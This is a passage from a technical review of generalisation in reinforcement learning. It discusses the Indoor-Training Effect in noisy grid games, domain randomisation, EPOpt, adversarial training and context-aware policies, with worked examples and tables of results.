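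Malik and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that builds the policy one step at a time. At each step it samples n environments, tries every action in each, and adds the immediate reward to an estimate of the best return possible from the next state. It then keeps the action with the highest average. This works because a single policy can nearly achieve all of those best returns at once. Under Weak Proximity, each environment might need different actions from the next state on, so the average could be a return that no single policy achieves.

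The required number of samples is n = (H²/ε²)·log(2H|A|/δ), where ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With H = 50, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.1 million environments at each of the 50 steps. The number grows only polynomially with H. The proof also assumes deterministic transitions that are the same in all environments, and Malik and colleagues call the setting a toy. The lower bound proves that hard cases exist, but doesn't show that games or robots are among them. Researchers have no agreed test for whether a practical family of environments satisfies either condition.

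Newer theory mostly adds structure to make guarantees possible. In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) derive a bound that accounts for the correlation between successive steps of experience. It does so through the mixing time, which measures how long a process takes to become nearly independent of its earlier states. The bound is informative for Soft Actor-Critic on several continuous control tasks, unlike the simulation lemma in the examples above. It covers learning from limited, correlated data, not changes to the environment after training, such as a floor becoming slippery.

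*Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs* (2026) covers changing contexts, but for an agent that keeps learning. Regret is the total reward the agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy. The proof relies on a guarantee that the learned model of the dynamics generalises across contexts, so part of the difficulty is in learning the model rather than the policy.

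*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) considers policies that must work in a new context without further training. It assumes that physical equations determine the dynamics and that the context supplies their parameters. Under its structural assumptions, training in a single context can be enough to generalise to others. For example, a designer who knows how friction enters the equations can use data from one floor to infer something about another. The equations don't help in this way with a new camera image or a new goal.

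## Controlled experiments with random transitions: training without noise and testing with it

Worst-case results such as the simulation lemma bound how much return a policy can lose when transition probabilities change, but they don't show which environment to train in. In some experiments with small grid games, agents trained without noise did better in a noisy game than agents trained in that game, although the test environment is the natural place to train, since the agent practises there with exactly the disturbances it will face. The most likely explanation is that the agents trained with noise still had a lot to learn when training stopped.

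### The Indoor-Training Effect

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, compare the phenomenon to a tennis player preparing for a windy outdoor match by practising indoors. They wrote their own grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, building on teaching code from Berkeley, rather than using the emulator that runs the original Atari games. Their Pac-Man moves one cell at a time through a small maze. It earns 20 points for each food pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 for each step and 200 for dying. (The appendix to the paper's 2024 preprint instead gives 10 points for a pellet and a loss of 500 for dying.) The games are small enough for a program to list every reachable state and calculate the full table of transition probabilities, which the researchers could then alter directly.

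To add noise, they draw a random number δⱼ for every possible next state j from a normal distribution with mean 0. If N is the number of states and pⱼ is the original probability of moving to state j, the new probability is

p̃ⱼ = (N·pⱼ + δⱼ) / (N + Σₖ δₖ)

The standard deviation of δ is 0.1 in the low-noise games and 0.5 in the high-noise games. Multiplying pⱼ by N keeps the noise from outweighing the ordinary moves when there are many states. The researchers draw the noise values before each game, and the game samples the next state from the altered table at every step.

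Suppose a game has only four states, and some action normally leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. One set of noise values might change the probabilities as follows.

| Next state | Original probability | Noise δ | Result of the formula | With negative entries set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.05 | 50.9% | 50.1% |
| 2 | 50% | −0.08 | 47.6% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 0% | 0.12 | 3.0% | 2.9% |
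| 4 | 0% | −0.06 | −1.5% | 0% |

State 3 was impossible before and now follows about 3% of the time. State 4 gets a negative probability, which is meaningless. The formula gives a negative probability to about half of all previously impossible transitions, because half of the values from a normal distribution with mean 0 are negative. Bono and colleagues don't explain how their program handles negative probabilities, although the choice affects how noisy the games are. In a game with many states, setting them to zero would make the total chance of a previously impossible move about 4% per step at low noise and 17% at high noise. Using their absolute values would make it about 7% and 29%.

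To a player, many of these moves look like teleportation. The method first appeared in Bono's (2022) master's thesis, *On Structured Domain Generation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, in which 20 people also played the noisy game. They did worse than the trained programs, perhaps because a person needs a moment to react when Pac-Man suddenly appears somewhere else.

The study covers 60 game variants: 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. They differ in grid layout, the behaviour of the ghosts or the opposing paddle, and noise level. Because 18 of the variants have no added noise and six have teleporting ghosts, the 60 are not separate demonstrations of the effect. "Without noise" means only without added noise, since the ghosts still move at random.

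For each noisy game, they compared two agents. The "Learnability" agent trained and tested in the noisy game. The "Generalization" agent trained in the game without noise and then took the same noisy test. Most of the agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state, or a close relative called SARSA. After each step, Q-learning updates one entry:

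Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and α is the step size, fixed at 0.05. SARSA replaces the maximum with the estimate for the action the agent takes next. Both algorithms also have to explore. The researchers tried ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action with probability ε, and Boltzmann exploration, which favours actions with higher estimates. They trained 500 agents per condition for 1,000 episodes each, and ran 10 test episodes after every 10 training episodes.

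On the largest Pac-Man maze, the agents trained without noise scored higher than the noise-trained agents in the noisy tests, and were still ahead at the end of training. This held at both noise levels, with both algorithms and both kinds of exploration. In Pong and Breakout, they did at least as well as the noise-trained agents. Bono and colleagues report p < 0.001 for these differences, but with 500 agents per condition even a small difference can reach that level, and they plot the scores without tabulating them. There were exceptions, including one comparison on a smaller maze with randomly moving ghosts, where the noise-trained agents finished ahead.

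The preprint's appendix repeats the Pac-Man experiments with DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network. Bono and colleagues trained 50 DQN agents for 10,000 episodes and describe the results as consistent with their other results. Their discussion still lists deep reinforcement learning as an open question.

They also changed the games in ways that a player would recognise. When tested with teleporting ghosts, agents trained with randomly moving ghosts outscored agents trained with teleporting ones. In Pong, agents tested against one type of paddle did slightly better if they had trained against a different type. The main text and the captions differ on which type was used for training. According to the text, the better agents trained against a random paddle and were tested against a ball-following one. The captions reverse this. Only the captions' version fits the idea of training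 with less noise than in the test, because a ball-following paddle is more predictable than a random one.

### The exploration analysis

To look for an explanation, Bono and colleagues compared what the agents had explored. For each game, they took all the state-action combinations that at least one of the two agents had tried and calculated D, the percentage that only one had tried. If both agents tried the same 90 combinations, the noise-trained agent alone tried 8 more, and the other agent alone tried 2 more, D is 10%.

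On average, D was larger in games where the noise-trained agent won. This makes sense because a table has no useful estimate for an action the agent has never tried. An agent trained without noise may therefore act badly in states it reaches only through noise.

A second statistic seems to conflict with this result. Bono and colleagues define the reward gap as the score of the agent trained without noise minus the score of the noise-trained agent, and they report a rank correlation between D and this gap of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. The advantage of noise-free training therefore tended to be larger when the agents' exploration differed more. The group averages suggest the opposite, as does the paper's conclusion that the effect is associated with similar exploration.

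The preprint and the published version contain the same definition and the same positive numbers. The simplest explanation is that the researchers subtracted the scores in the opposite order when calculating the correlations. Both statistics could be right if D rose with the reward gap within each group of games, despite the difference between the groups, but Bono and colleagues report no such pattern. The correlations are therefore weak evidence until someone recalculates them.

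D also ignores how often an agent tried each action. In a noisy game, one try reveals little about an action's average result.

### Limited training as an explanation

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning reaches the policy with the highest average score in a game if it keeps trying every action in every state and its step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Under those conditions, an agent trained without noise could at best match one trained with it when both are tested in the noisy game. The Indoor-Training Effect in Q-learning must therefore come from limited training, the constant step size or insufficient exploration, unless the code has an error. This is an inference from theory and the published settings, and Bono and colleagues did not test it.

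The guarantee assumes that the noisy game has one fixed table of transition probabilities. If the program draws a new table for each game, the agent faces a mixture of slightly different games. With many states, however, the tables' overall effects are so similar that the difference is unlikely to matter.

A small example shows how noise slows learning. Suppose that at some junction, turning left is worth 100 points and turning right is worth 90. If noise gives every move a 4% chance of sending Pac-Man into a ghost, which is worth −200 points, the average values fall to 88 and 78.4. Turning left is still better, but individual outcomes vary so much that an agent needs about 200 tries of each turn to rank them correctly with 95% probability, even if it averages all its experience. An agent trained without noise needs only one try of each to learn the same ranking, which is also correct in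 the noisy game.

The constant step size adds to the problem. With α = 0.05, a single landing on a ghost lowers the estimate for the left turn from 100 to 85, below the estimate for the right turn. The agent then turns left less often, so it takes longer to correct the mistake. These reversals continue however long training lasts, because the step size never shrinks. If it were 1/n on the nth try, the same accident on the hundredth try would lower the estimate by only 3 points. SARSA also estimates the return of a policy that is still exploring, so it may miss the optimum even with unlimited data unless exploration fades out.

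Random jumps also change the best policy surprisingly little. Suppose that with probability p the game jumps to a state chosen at random from all states, whatever the agent does. If s′ is the state that would normally follow, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = (1−p)·[r(s, a) + γV(s′)] + p·C

where C is the average value of a random jump. C is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best at that step. Working through the algebra, the best policy turns out to be the one for the noise-free game with a discount factor of γ(1−p) instead of γ. With γ = 0.9, the value in the preprint's appendix, and p = 0.04, the new factor is 0.864. The agent should give slightly less weight to distant rewards, but noise-free training otherwise prepares it well. This equivalence is exact only for a game that never ends. Pac-Man ends when the player dies or eats all the food, so here it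 is an approximation.

Bono's thesis gives some evidence that the length of training matters. On one maze, the agents' scores in the noise-free game soon stopped improving, but their scores in noisy tests kept rising as noise-free training continued. In another experiment, DQN agents trained first in a noisy game and then in the noise-free one. The early noise slowed their learning, but they still reached the usual score.

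Bono's thesis also reports that a large gap to the noise-free score remained even when the noise had a standard deviation of only 10⁻¹¹, which is harder to explain. By the simulation lemma, noise this small, applied with the published formula, changes any fixed policy's discounted value by less than a millionth of a point. Either the program applied the noise differently at that stage, or something else differed between the two conditions. The published study came later and may not share the problem, but a replication should include a near-zero noise level as a check.

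Because the transition tables are explicit, a standard planning algorithm such as value iteration can calculate the best achievable return for each noisy maze. Researchers could then run a decisive experiment by training both kinds of agent for 10 or 100 times as long and comparing their returns with this optimum. They would need to test both constant and shrinking step sizes, and both ordinary exploration and equally frequent practice of every action in every state.

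If limited training is the cause, the noise-trained Q-learning agents should catch up and approach the optimum when the step size shrinks and they practice in every state. If they still remain clearly behind, the most likely cause is an error in the code. The experiment should also give both agents the same number of steps, because Pac-Man may die sooner in a noisy game, leaving the noise-trained agent fewer moves to learn from in 1,000 episodes. As of December 2026, no independent replication of the study or critique that runs this test appears to have been published.

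Bono and colleagues suggest that the effect could help train robots. MIT News also presented it as a training method in *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*. The evidence for it so far comes only from small grid games, and experiments on other tasks have given different results.

### Noise during training and a noise-free test

Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) ran the opposite experiment in *MDP Playground*, with noise in training but not in evaluation. Their basic toy environment has eight states and eight actions. With a chosen probability, the environment moves to a random state other than the correct next one. They trained DQN, an improved version of it called Rainbow, and A3C, which trains a policy on experience from several copies of the environment at once.

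A noise probability of only 0.02 clearly reduced the reward during training, but the same agents lost much less reward when tested without noise. Much of the drop in training reward therefore came from noise disrupting the episodes, and the agents still learned useful policies.

A3C scored higher in the noise-free evaluation when it had trained with noisy transitions, and DQN showed a slight tendency to do the same. The benefit to A3C was clear only when the noise added to rewards had a standard deviation of at most 1. Rajan and colleagues suspect that A3C explores too little on its own and that random transitions take it to states it would otherwise miss. They also saw transition noise improve performance in some Atari games, and note that a small amount of it works almost like ε-greedy exploration.

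A3C also performed better when trained in a different environment than when trained in the test environment, but in its case the training environment was the noisier one. Random transitions give an agent more varied experience but make each outcome less informative. On balance, this can help an agent that explores too little, but it may hurt a Q-learning agent that already explores widely and has only 1,000 episodes.

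### A simulated walker trained with and without noise

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made a comparison closer to that of Bono and colleagues, using PPO and a simulated two-legged walker. They trained some policies without noise and others with noise at a scale of 0.2, then tested both at several noise levels. The noise was redrawn at every step and affected one of three things: the observations, the actions, or physical conditions such as wind and friction. The table shows average test returns over 12 training runs with 20 test episodes each.

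| Noise in the test | Test noise level | Trained without noise | Trained with noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 0.2 | 2,522 | 3,036 |
| Observations | 0.4 | 938 | 1,304 |
| Actions | 0.2 | 2,096 | 3,044 |
| Actions | 0.4 | 920 | 1,952 |
| Physical conditions | 0.2 | 3,134 | 3,225 |
| Physical conditions | 0.4 | 2,529 | 2,660 |

Training with action noise raised the test return by 45% when the test noise matched the training noise, and more than doubled it when the test noise was twice as strong. In a test without noise, the average return was slightly lower than for policies trained without noise (3,597 compared with 3,679). Training with noisy physical conditions made little difference. The walker therefore shows no Indoor-Training Effect. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) also reports that training with noise improved language-model agents in tests both with and without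 noise.

Action noise is a form of transition noise because it makes the outcome of a chosen action random. The walker can prepare for it, for example with a gait that leaves more room for error, but training without noise gives it little incentive to learn one. Pac-Man can do almost nothing about a jump to a random cell. This difference may explain why noisy training helped the walker but not the Pac-Man agents, although the two studies also used different algorithms and amounts of training.

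Zhao and colleagues also found that, on some of their five tasks, training was more likely to fail altogether with noise, especially when the noise affected the observations. This fits the view that noise makes learning harder even when agents gain something useful from it.

### Sticky actions

Noise in the transitions can also expose memorised sequences of actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2018) recommended *sticky actions* for this purpose. At each step, the emulator ignores the agent's choice with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous action. This defeats programs like Brute. If a memorised route has 20 turns, the chance that all of them happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. An agent that looks at the screen can notice a missed turn and correct it.

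Researchers normally use sticky actions in both training and evaluation, so they are still testing the policy in the environment it was trained in, which doesn't show how it would perform on new levels.

Sticky actions would also be a useful addition to Bono and colleagues' experiment, because an agent can plan for them. Suppose Pac-Man runs towards a ghost and plans to turn off at the last junction. With sticky actions, it misses the turn one time in four, so the best policy turns off earlier. Training without sticky actions doesn't teach this, because the late turn always works there. If the limited-training explanation is right, agents trained with sticky actions should eventually score clearly higher in the sticky game than agents trained without them. With random jumps, the best policies for the noisy and noise-free games are so similar that, after long training, the two kinds of agent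 should score nearly the same.

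## Simulator experiments that change the physics

Random jumps barely change the best way to play Pac-Man, but a heavier torso or a more slippery floor may require a simulated robot to walk differently. Physics simulators make such changes easy to study because researchers can set mass, friction, gravity and motor strength directly. Researchers usually train a policy at some settings, freeze its weights and then test it at many settings inside and outside the training range.

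### Three ranges of physics

Early studies of this kind each used their own tasks and measures. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a common protocol and compared six methods with it. They adapted six simulated control tasks. Four are classic problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill, swinging up a two-link pendulum and holding a single pendulum upright. The other two are walking robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Each task has two or three adjustable parameters and comes in three versions. These are the settings for Hopper:

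| Parameter | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.60, or 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750, or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Sliding friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

In the Random and Extreme versions, the simulator draws a new value for each parameter at the start of every episode. In the Extreme version, every parameter lies outside its Random range, so no test combines an unfamiliar friction with a familiar motor and torso. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default settings would struggle in the Random version and fail in the Extreme one. The absolute scores therefore depend on these ranges.

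"Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" measures the percentage of successful episodes instead of the return. A heavier torso changes the energy penalty in Hopper's reward, but success still means walking 20 metres. The "default" score comes from training and testing at the default settings, and the "interpolation" score from training and testing in the Random version. The "extrapolation" score is the geometric mean of the success rates for three train-test pairs: Default to Random, Default to Extreme, and Random to Extreme. If these rates were 80%, 40% and 20%, the score would be 40%. Two of the three rates come from policies trained at a single setting, so the score doesn't isolate how well policies trained on varied settings perform outside their training range.

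### Training for the average and for the worst cases

*Domain randomisation* trains one policy across many randomly varied simulators. The designer chooses which parameters to vary and how widely. The simulator draws a new context c from p(c) for each episode, the policy runs, usually without receiving c, and an ordinary learning algorithm updates it. Repeating this maximises the average return over the chosen distribution:

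maximise over π: E[R(π, c)], with c drawn from p(c)

A2C, a relative of A3C, trains a policy together with an estimate of its return. Packer and colleagues call PPO and A2C "vanilla" algorithms, but training either one in the Random version is domain randomisation.

A policy with a high average return can still fail badly in a few simulators. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) addresses this by training only on the worst episodes. In each iteration, the algorithm draws 240 simulators from p(c) and runs the policy for one episode in each. It then updates the policy using only the fraction ε of episodes with the lowest returns, which is 24 episodes when ε = 0.1. The objective is the average return over the worst fraction ε of simulators, which statisticians call the *conditional value at risk*. Setting ε = 1 gives domain randomisation, while a very small ε approaches the worst-case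 objective of robust MDPs. Starting with a small ε made learning unstable, so Rajeswaran and colleagues used ε = 1 for the first iterations and lowered it later.

The best policy can depend on the objective. Suppose a robot will walk on one of four equally likely floors, and its designer can choose among three gaits with the following returns.

| Gait | Carpet | Wood | Wet tile | Ice | Average | Average of worst half | Worst |
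|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 100 | 90 | 50 | 0 | **60** | 25 | 0 |
| Walk | 70 | 65 | 55 | 30 | 55 | **42.5** | 30 |
| Shuffle | 40 | 40 | 40 | 36 | 39 | 38 | **36** |

The sprint scores best under domain randomisation, the walk under EPOpt with ε = 0.5, and the shuffle under a pure worst-case objective. Choosing the shuffle gains 36 points on ice but loses more than a third of the average return. According to Biedenkapp, randomised training often gives a policy that is suboptimal in individual environments, and worst-case training lowers average performance further by making the policy conservative.

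Rajeswaran and colleagues varied Hopper's torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, then tested the policies on a grid of settings. Caution reduced performance only slightly in these experiments.

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | not listed here |
| Random simulators, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
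| Random simulators, ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Random simulators, ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Training on random simulators nearly doubled the mean return. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 then reduced the mean by 5% but more than doubled the return at the 10th percentile. Lowering it further to 0.05 reduced both returns, perhaps because each update then used only 12 episodes.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also tested policies across a range of torso masses. They trained three policies, each at a single mass of 3, 6 or 9, and each one fell over when the mass was even slightly different. An EPOpt policy trained on masses centred on 6 performed well almost everywhere from 3 to 9.

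### Plain algorithms against specialised ones

Packer and colleagues' comparison was less favourable to EPOpt. They also tested RL², which uses a recurrent network to adapt from experience during the test. The other methods in the table use networks without memory. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over six tasks and five runs.

| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
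|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

Packer and colleagues conclude that plain algorithms generalise better than the specialised methods. Their results support this for RL² and for EPOpt with A2C, but EPOpt with PPO had the highest interpolation score of all and beat plain PPO at extrapolation. It did better than plain PPO on the three tasks with continuous actions (Hopper, HalfCheetah and the single pendulum) and worse on the other three. On Hopper, it nearly doubled PPO's interpolation score of 40%.

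EPOpt with A2C had a default score of only 2%. It failed to learn the task at all, so the score is little evidence about generalisation. The training budget may be partly responsible. Every method had 15,000 episodes, and EPOpt collected 100 per iteration and used all of them for the first 100 iterations. It then trained on only the worst tenth for the remaining 50 iterations. Those iterations used 500 episodes in total, compared with 2,400 in Rajeswaran and colleagues' runs with ε = 0.1. A2C usually updates once from each batch, while PPO reuses each batch several times, so a small number of batches would hurt A2C more. In the Default version, all 100 simulators are also identical, so the "worst" episodes are just the unluckiest. Packer and colleagues did not test these explanations.

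RL²'s weakness with PPO may come partly from its recurrent network, since plain PPO with a recurrent network scored only 27% at the default settings. But plain A2C learned well with a recurrent network, so the network alone cannot explain RL²'s low score with A2C. RL² did succeed on one task, the single pendulum, where with A2C it reached almost 100% at interpolation and 82% at extrapolation.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks in how well plain training generalises. A2C balanced a pole on a cart in 100% of interpolation tests and scored 94% at extrapolation. On Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, PPO fell from 86% at the default settings to 40% at interpolation and 10% at extrapolation.

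### Training against an opponent

Domain randomisation and EPOpt both require a list of parameters to vary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) argues that nobody can list every way a simulator may differ from the environment where the policy will be used. Its method, RARL, represents the differences as forces. For example, a motor that pushes a 6 kg body with 18 newtons accelerates it at 3 m/s². If the body weighs 9 kg, it accelerates at 2 m/s². An opposing force of 6 newtons on the original body also reduces its acceleration to 2 m/s², so a policy that can cope with the force is partly prepared for the extra mass.

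RARL trains two policies in the same simulator. The *protagonist* tries to do the task, and the *adversary* pushes on chosen points of the body, such as Hopper's foot. The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. The two take turns learning, protagonist first, each for some iterations while the other's weights stay fixed. The adversary has to keep learning because the protagonist could otherwise overfit to one pattern of pushes. The designer limits the adversary's strength, since a protagonist facing too strong an adversary can never succeed and learns nothing useful. If the strength is set to zero, the method reduces to ordinary training.

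Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with different random seeds. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, a swimming robot and a two-legged walker, RARL policies earned a higher average reward than baseline policies, even without disturbances. Pinto and colleagues also report that RARL policies performed better when mass and friction changed. But the baseline policies had trained in a single unvaried simulator, so these results don't establish that an adversary works better than random variation. In practice, an adversary's forces are also an imperfect substitute for changes in mass. An adversary that pushes only on the foot can't exactly reproduce the effect of a heavy torso, and it will apply many forces that no change in mass would cause.

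Balancing the two learners remains difficult. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary can learn faster than the protagonist, which leads to excessive disturbances and unstable training. To address this, it optimises the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated squared disturbance, so a large disturbance yields a low ratio unless it causes a correspondingly large cost. It tests policies under both forces and changed masses, and compares them with domain randomisation.

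### Policies that receive the context

The methods above mostly produce one policy that must act the same way in a given state whatever the physics. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, show exactly when this limits performance. For any two contexts, either a single policy is optimal in both, or there is at least one *conflict state* that the agent can reach in both but where the optimal actions differ, as in Biedenkapp's toy example with two actions.

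Benjamins and colleagues built CARL, a library that adds adjustable contexts to existing tasks, including walking robots, Super Mario levels and RNA design. Nearly all of its 145 context features affect the dynamics. In one experiment, they trained a Soft Actor-Critic agent to swing up a pendulum at the default settings, then scaled each parameter from 0.1 to 2.2 times its default. Changes to the starting angle and speed had little effect, while changes to gravity, length, the simulator's time step and the maximum speed greatly reduced performance. The decline was gradual for some parameters and sudden for others. For example, the task abruptly became easier once the maximum speed rose above about 0.7 times its default.

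Some settings in such a sweep are harder for any policy, or even impossible, so a falling curve doesn't prove that the policy generalises poorly. Benjamins and colleagues therefore define the *optimality gap*, the difference between the best achievable return and the policy's return, averaged over contexts. They estimated it for pole balancing by training one general agent on 64 pole lengths and a separate specialist on each length. The general agent, which did not receive the pole length as input, scored at least 30 points lower on average than the specialists and completed about 40% fewer episodes. Most of the lengths were therefore solvable, but one policy had trouble handling them all.

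The obvious remedy is to append the context to the observation. When a simulated walker moved through fluids of varying viscosity, agents that received the viscosity learned faster and performed better. Agents that received every context feature, including those that never changed, failed more often in testing than agents that received only the viscosity. For the pendulum with varying length, the context made no meaningful difference on average. When both gravity and pole length varied in the balancing task, the agent without the context did much better. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the two effects cancel, since stronger gravity makes a pole fall faster and a longer pole falls more slowly. Agents did not reliably handle new combinations of familiar values, with or without the context.

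How the context enters the network also matters. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024) studied this with Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined episodes. If the context is only part of the observation, the model has to retain it throughout an imagined episode, which has no new observations. The paper's *contextual recurrent state-space model* instead supplies the context directly to the policy and to the parts that predict the next state, the image and the reward. The table gives scores for contexts outside the training range, scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is an expert trained for a nearby context.

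| Agent | Pole balancing from images, new pole lengths | Walker from numerical readings, new gravity and motor strength |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at default settings only | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Varied training, context hidden | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Varied training, context in the observation | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Varied training, context built into the model | 0.37 | 0.68 |

Varied training helped in both tasks. Building in the context more than doubled the pole-balancing score, but on the walker the agent without the context did best. Within the training range, all three agents with varied training scored above 0.96 on both tasks. Building in the context gave the best average results across all of Prasanna and colleagues' experiments. The model's image predictions suggest why building in the context helped with pole balancing. When the pole was longer than any in training, the model with built-in context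 tried to draw the extra length, while the model with the context in its observation drew the longest pole from training.

### Policies that infer the context

Outside a simulator, the friction or mass may be unknown, so the policy has to infer it from what has happened so far. The usual approach is to train a small network, the *context encoder*, to summarise recent transitions in a few numbers that help a second network predict the next state. The policy then receives this summary along with its observation. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a policy needs only the information that affects its own behaviour, not everything that affects the dynamics. They drop the prediction task and train the encoder directly on the errors of the policy and its value estimate.

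On a four-legged robot with varying torso mass, this method scored 1.06 outside the training range, compared with 0.95 for an encoder trained on prediction. Appending the true mass gave much worse results than either. However, a score of 1 in this experiment is the performance of an agent trained only at the default mass, so inferring the context was only slightly better than training without variation. On the pendulum, this method scored 1.01 inside the training range, compared with 0.47 for the predictive encoder, but outside the range it did no better than random actions.

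The new method also failed in the hill-climbing car task. Engine power ranged from −5 to 5 during training, and a negative value makes the car accelerate in the opposite direction. The new method earned far more reward than the predictive encoder during training but scored lower in tests. It scored 0.32 against the encoder's 0.58 when engine power was inside the training range, and −0.12 against 0.55 when it was outside.

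*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* studies reversals of this kind. Suppose the right action is a = c·k·x, where x is the distance to the target, k is a constant and c is +1 or −1 depending on how the motor is wired. A policy that averages the two cases always outputs zero. A network that receives x and c as separate inputs has to approximate their product. A *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the weights of another network, can turn c directly into the weight c·k, which the other network then multiplies by x.

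The proposed method, DMA*-SH, uses an encoder to infer the context from a short window of recent transitions. A hypernetwork turns the inferred context into weights for a small layer shared by the policy, the value estimate and a dynamics model. Only the dynamics model's prediction errors train the encoder and the hypernetwork, and the method blocks the policy's errors from reaching them. Ndir and colleagues made the opposite choice. A variant with separate hypernetworks, in which the policy's errors trained the policy's own hypernetwork, learned more slowly. Together with the results for the hill-climbing car, this suggests that prediction is the better training signal when the context reverses the effect of an action. The two studies use different architectures, so the comparison is indirect.

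The experiments used 20 training contexts and two groups of tasks. In *overlapping* tasks, such as a walker with varying gravity and motor strength, one policy can do well in every context. In *non-overlapping* tasks, such as those with reversed or swapped motors, any policy that has no memory and isn't given the context does badly in at least one context. The scores below are averages over training and test contexts, scaled between fixed bounds for each task.

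| Method | Overlapping tasks | Non-overlapping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Known context appended to the state | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Known context fed to hypernetworks | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DMA*-SH, context inferred | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Appending the context brought no gain in the overlapping tasks and a very large one in the others. This is consistent with the argument about conflict states and helps explain the mixed results in CARL, where most contexts are masses, lengths and similar quantities. DMA*-SH's reported advantage of 58.1% over domain randomisation on held-out contexts also comes from tasks in which most contexts conflict. A designer who expects only moderate changes in mass or gravity has much less to gain.

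### Shaping the reward with few training environments

Sometimes a developer can train in only one or a few simulators. Others may be willing to test a policy in their own environments and report its score, but not to share the data. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use such scores to change the training reward. The new reward is

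r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + ν·φ(s, a)

where φ lists the normalised state and action values and ν gives each a weight. A weight might, for example, penalise high joint speeds that only pay off on a floor with good grip.

The GERS method starts with a PPO policy trained at the default physics. An evolutionary search then proposes 60 sets of reward weights. For each set, PPO continues training the policy in the same single environment with the altered reward. GERS then measures the resulting policy's average score under the original reward in 25 validation environments. The search moves towards the better weights, the best of the 60 policies becomes the next starting point, and the cycle repeats up to 100 times. The validation environments scale two parameters, such as torso mass and floor friction, by factors from 0.1 to 3. The table shows average returns in 100 new environments from the same range,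 over five runs.

| Task | PPO, one environment | Domain randomisation, 26 environments | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

GERS roughly matched domain randomisation, which trained directly on the 25 validation environments as well as the default one. Usaratniwart and colleagues report that none of the differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, no difference could have been significant with five runs per method, because the smallest p-value their two-sided rank test can give is 2/252, or 0.0079, which is above their corrected threshold of 0.00625. On the pendulum and Hopper, the comparison of GERS with PPO gave this minimum p-value, which means that every GERS run beat every PPO run. The evidence for an improvement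 on those two tasks is therefore better than "not significant" suggests.

The cause of the improvement is less certain. A full search uses 6,000 short PPO training runs, totalling about 490 million steps, compared with 30 million for the PPO baseline and 50 million for domain randomisation. It also selects the policy with the best validation score at every cycle. This selection could raise test scores even with a fixed reward, and Usaratniwart and colleagues leave that experiment to future work. When they extended the test to 4.5 times the default values, GERS usually coped with one parameter outside the range but not with two.

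### Changes that nobody parameterised

A sweep measures performance only along the parameters the experimenter chose to vary. In the example with four floors, a designer who forgets about ice and trains for the worst case will choose the walk, which appears to guarantee 55 but earns the robot only 30 on ice.

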